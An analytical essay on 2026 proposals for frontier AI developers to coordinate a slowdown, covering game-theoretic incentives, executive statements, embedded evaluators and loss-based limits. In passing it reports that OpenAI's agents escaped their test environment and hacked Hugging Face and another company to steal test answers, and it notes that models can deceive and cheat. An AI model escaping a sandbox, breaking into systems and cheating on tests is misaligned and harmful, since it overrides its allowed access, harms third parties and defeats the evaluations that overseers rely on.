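A threshold of four is easier to reach, but it brings back some of the temptation to stay out. Once four developers have signed, the fifth expects 25.6 if it stays out and 18 if it joins, so each would prefer to be the one that stays out. If two of them refuse to sign for that reason, the agreement never starts. A threshold of three would not work here, because three developers slowing down without the others would expect 9.8 each, less than they get by racing.

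### How such promises fail

"Slowing down" might mean training smaller models, releasing fewer of them, or keeping AI systems out of AI research. If the five developers sign without choosing a definition, each can sincerely believe that it has slowed down and that some rival hasn't. A developer that believes this considers itself free to race, the others follow, and all five are back at 12. A developer that never meant to slow down can pick whichever definition it already meets.

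Even a clear promise fails if companies can break it secretly. Suppose all five have signed, and let c be the chance that the others catch a cheat early enough to resume racing on equal terms. A developer that cheats expects 25.6 if it gets away with it and 12 if it doesn't, so it keeps its promise only if:

18 > 25.6 × (1 − c) + 12 × c

This requires c to be above about 56%. If a company that cheats keeps some of its lead after its rivals find out, the inspectors have to be better than that.

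One important company can also refuse to join. Its refusal ends the agreement if the threshold is five. With a threshold of four, the others can go ahead, but they expect 13.6 each instead of 18 while the outsider expects 25.6, and a second refusal would stop them. Anthropic's promise to delay until it matches its competitors' safeguards has the same weakness, since one careless rival is enough to release the company.

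A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until others meet the condition, so a company can make one just for the publicity. When Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he risked very little, since nobody expected them all to join.

### The July letter

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that its Claude models now wrote more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that escaped its test environment had hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, trying to steal the answers to a test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause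 its training.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later. The Next Web counted 1,134 signatories at first, and the number grew within days. The letter reads like a summary of the collective action problem. It says that the world may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical or governance tools to slow everyone down together.

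The signatories asked the US government for help in developing such tools, not for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the ability to slow down later, with a third party's support (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories made no promise about what they or their employers would do if the tools existed, so the letter was not a conditional commitment.

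*Pacing the Frontier* may still have made an agreement easier. A developer in the worked example has more reason to work toward one if it knows that its rivals see the same danger, and that they know it sees the danger too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, commenting that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination without waiting for the government.

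### The weekend of 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put AI risk on the front pages, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

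The four executives in Berkowitz's account, who do not include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, agreed in public that they were in a trap and wanted to get out together. No campaign had got that much from them before. But none of them said how much slower development should be, which rivals would have to join, or when it would start, so nobody could have used what they wrote that day to show, six months later, that one of them had broken a promise to slow down.

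Anthropic and OpenAI made more specific promises about outside evaluators. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them the same access as employees, and that Altman said OpenAI would let in outside evaluators too.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei is careful to say what pacing is not. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

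1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
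3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei placed slowing down itself under coordination among democracies, for which he offered no terms. Starting with evaluators makes sense, because they make cheating more likely to be caught, and a promise to slow down is worth little without them. The unconditional commitment was also the one that demanded the least of the company.

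Amodei also explains why he rejected the same idea in 2023. He thinks extra time would have been of little use then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair answer to the 2023 letter's demand for a six-month delay, but a weaker one to a campaigner who would reply that the time to set up inspections and agree on limits was before anyone needed them.

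In a second essay in November, Amodei moved towards legislation, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing in general. He still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord on what President Trump's administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories include Meta, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, so every major American developer now nominally supports outside scrutiny.

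Anthropic let in the six-person team from METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents. It says evaluators need expertise and should own no shares in the company. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has kept its own promise of access.

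On 5 November, METR published its first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

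This arrangement is less of a problem for a conditional commitment than it may seem, because an inspector who has seen everything can tell rivals whether Anthropic is keeping its word without showing them its research. Publishing the details could even make the race closer, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found can be dangerous. But if the details stay private, rivals and everyone else have to trust the inspector.

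The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

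Gyges wrote this a month before the team moved in, and METR has since shown some independence by announcing how much Anthropic had redacted. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can ask its inspectors to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. Such inspectors will probably notice a broken promise, but a company that has decided to break one can dismiss them first. Dismissing them would be a fairly clear warning, as long as rivals had agreed in advance to treat it as one.

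### The search for a speedometer

Companies can't promise to stay below a limit until they agree on what to measure. In the autumn, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would show whether a developer is handing its research over to AI, though Anthropic published them as information and set no limits.

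In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage in small fragments and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then:

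loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity, the other common form, is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Publishing the figures gave OpenAI's competitors useful information, so the proposal put OpenAI at some disadvantage.

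A limit on pretraining loss misses a great deal, because companies also improve models after pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could have made nearly all the progress of those years without breaking the agreement.

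A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite the first time the letter appears, so the model complies with any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and people might honestly disagree about whether some changes in training were tricks.

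Larsen and colleagues worry more about an "overhang". If a limit applies only to the models a company trains, its researchers will keep finding and storing better training methods. A thief could steal these methods, and a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and jump close to where it would have been without the agreement. In the worked example, this raises the reward for cheating above 25.6 and increases it the longer the agreement lasts. They would therefore limit research on training methods too. They still think that even the simple version would help, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's post did not name one.

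Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work this limit would cover in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply consistently. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but it would also restrict safety research. They prefer to exempt some work and, in doubtful cases, to count too much rather than too little.

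Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Mowshowitz had publicly called on the company to publish the curve four days earlier. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A cap on pretraining could push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica summarises the objection.

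Two competitors had published sensitive data within weeks of each other and begun to argue in public about how to write a limit. This was progress toward defining the trigger, but they had still not agreed on what to measure, what level to set, what milestone would lift the limit, or who would judge.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

OpenAI's newest public model in late July was GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, OpenAI's chart of losses went up to GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz calls a huge leap from GPT-5.2, and included a stronger model that only OpenAI could use. The chart gives no sign of a slowdown, but the company may have begun training some of these models before September, so the chart can't show what the September statements changed.

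These releases did not break any promise either, because Amodei had said that progress would "still seem fast" and nobody had specified a speed. When the trigger is undefined, a company can endorse a slower pace in September and release a much better model in the autumn without contradicting itself.

Companies have slowed or paused work on their own, for particular reasons. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and it paused training in September after Florida went to court. Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November. Each company could resume whenever it chose. These decisions show that a developer can stop for a while without its rivals, but not that developers can stop together.

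### Obstacles to a joint slowdown

Under American antitrust law, an agreement between OpenAI and Google to delay their models could look like a cartel even if both wanted only to prevent a disaster. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually, which might carry less legal risk than a contract. A court could still infer an agreement if companies discussed a limit in public and then all adopted it.

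The government's support is doubtful. The day after Amodei's essay, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. It has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

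Competition from China limits how long American companies would agree to wait. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. He hopes for an extra year or two, but if the American lead is shorter than a year, coordination among democracies can't provide that much time. The plan would then depend on an agreement with China, which he expects to be the hardest to get. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that Chinese developers had similar doubts.

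Companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, told a San Francisco conference three days after the essay to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November, and its new shareholders bought in expecting growth. Altman, by contrast, said on the weekend of the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That may be true, although OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic at the time and might have got a poor price for its shares.

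### What moved the executives

Campaigners can reasonably claim credit for the September statements. Four leaders of the companies that had ignored a call to slow down in 2023 made a similar call in 2026. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter and linked to it. But Coxon's resignation had also set off a surge of public and congressional anger that same week, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

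Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI, and the Hugging Face incident. He might not admit it if he had given in to pressure, but the dates partly support his account. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, and Altman spoke of pacing in July, so Coxon can't have given them the idea. Coxon's post more likely explains why four rivals all said it on the same Saturday. The Hugging Face incident can't explain Anthropic's call in June either, but it clearly affected Altman, and it gave the July letter a recent example of what its signatories feared.

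Other critics think the proposal serves the companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei is currently winning the race he proposes to slow. A limit that freezes every company's position benefits the leader most. Musk also had an interest, since Anthropic rents a great deal of computing power from him.

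This doesn't explain why OpenAI, which was behind, endorsed the idea and then published data that helped its competitors. Self-interest also isn't in itself a reason to object to a conditional commitment. In the worked example, all five developers sign because they expect to earn more, and their signing makes the world safer. Campaigners should worry about an agreement that improves the companies' reputations, or keeps newcomers out, without limiting what the signatories build.

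David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know they had only wanted regulation that favoured them. By early December, Anthropic had let in evaluators and delayed a model, and OpenAI had published its losses and proposed a limit, but neither had yet promised to stay below a limit.
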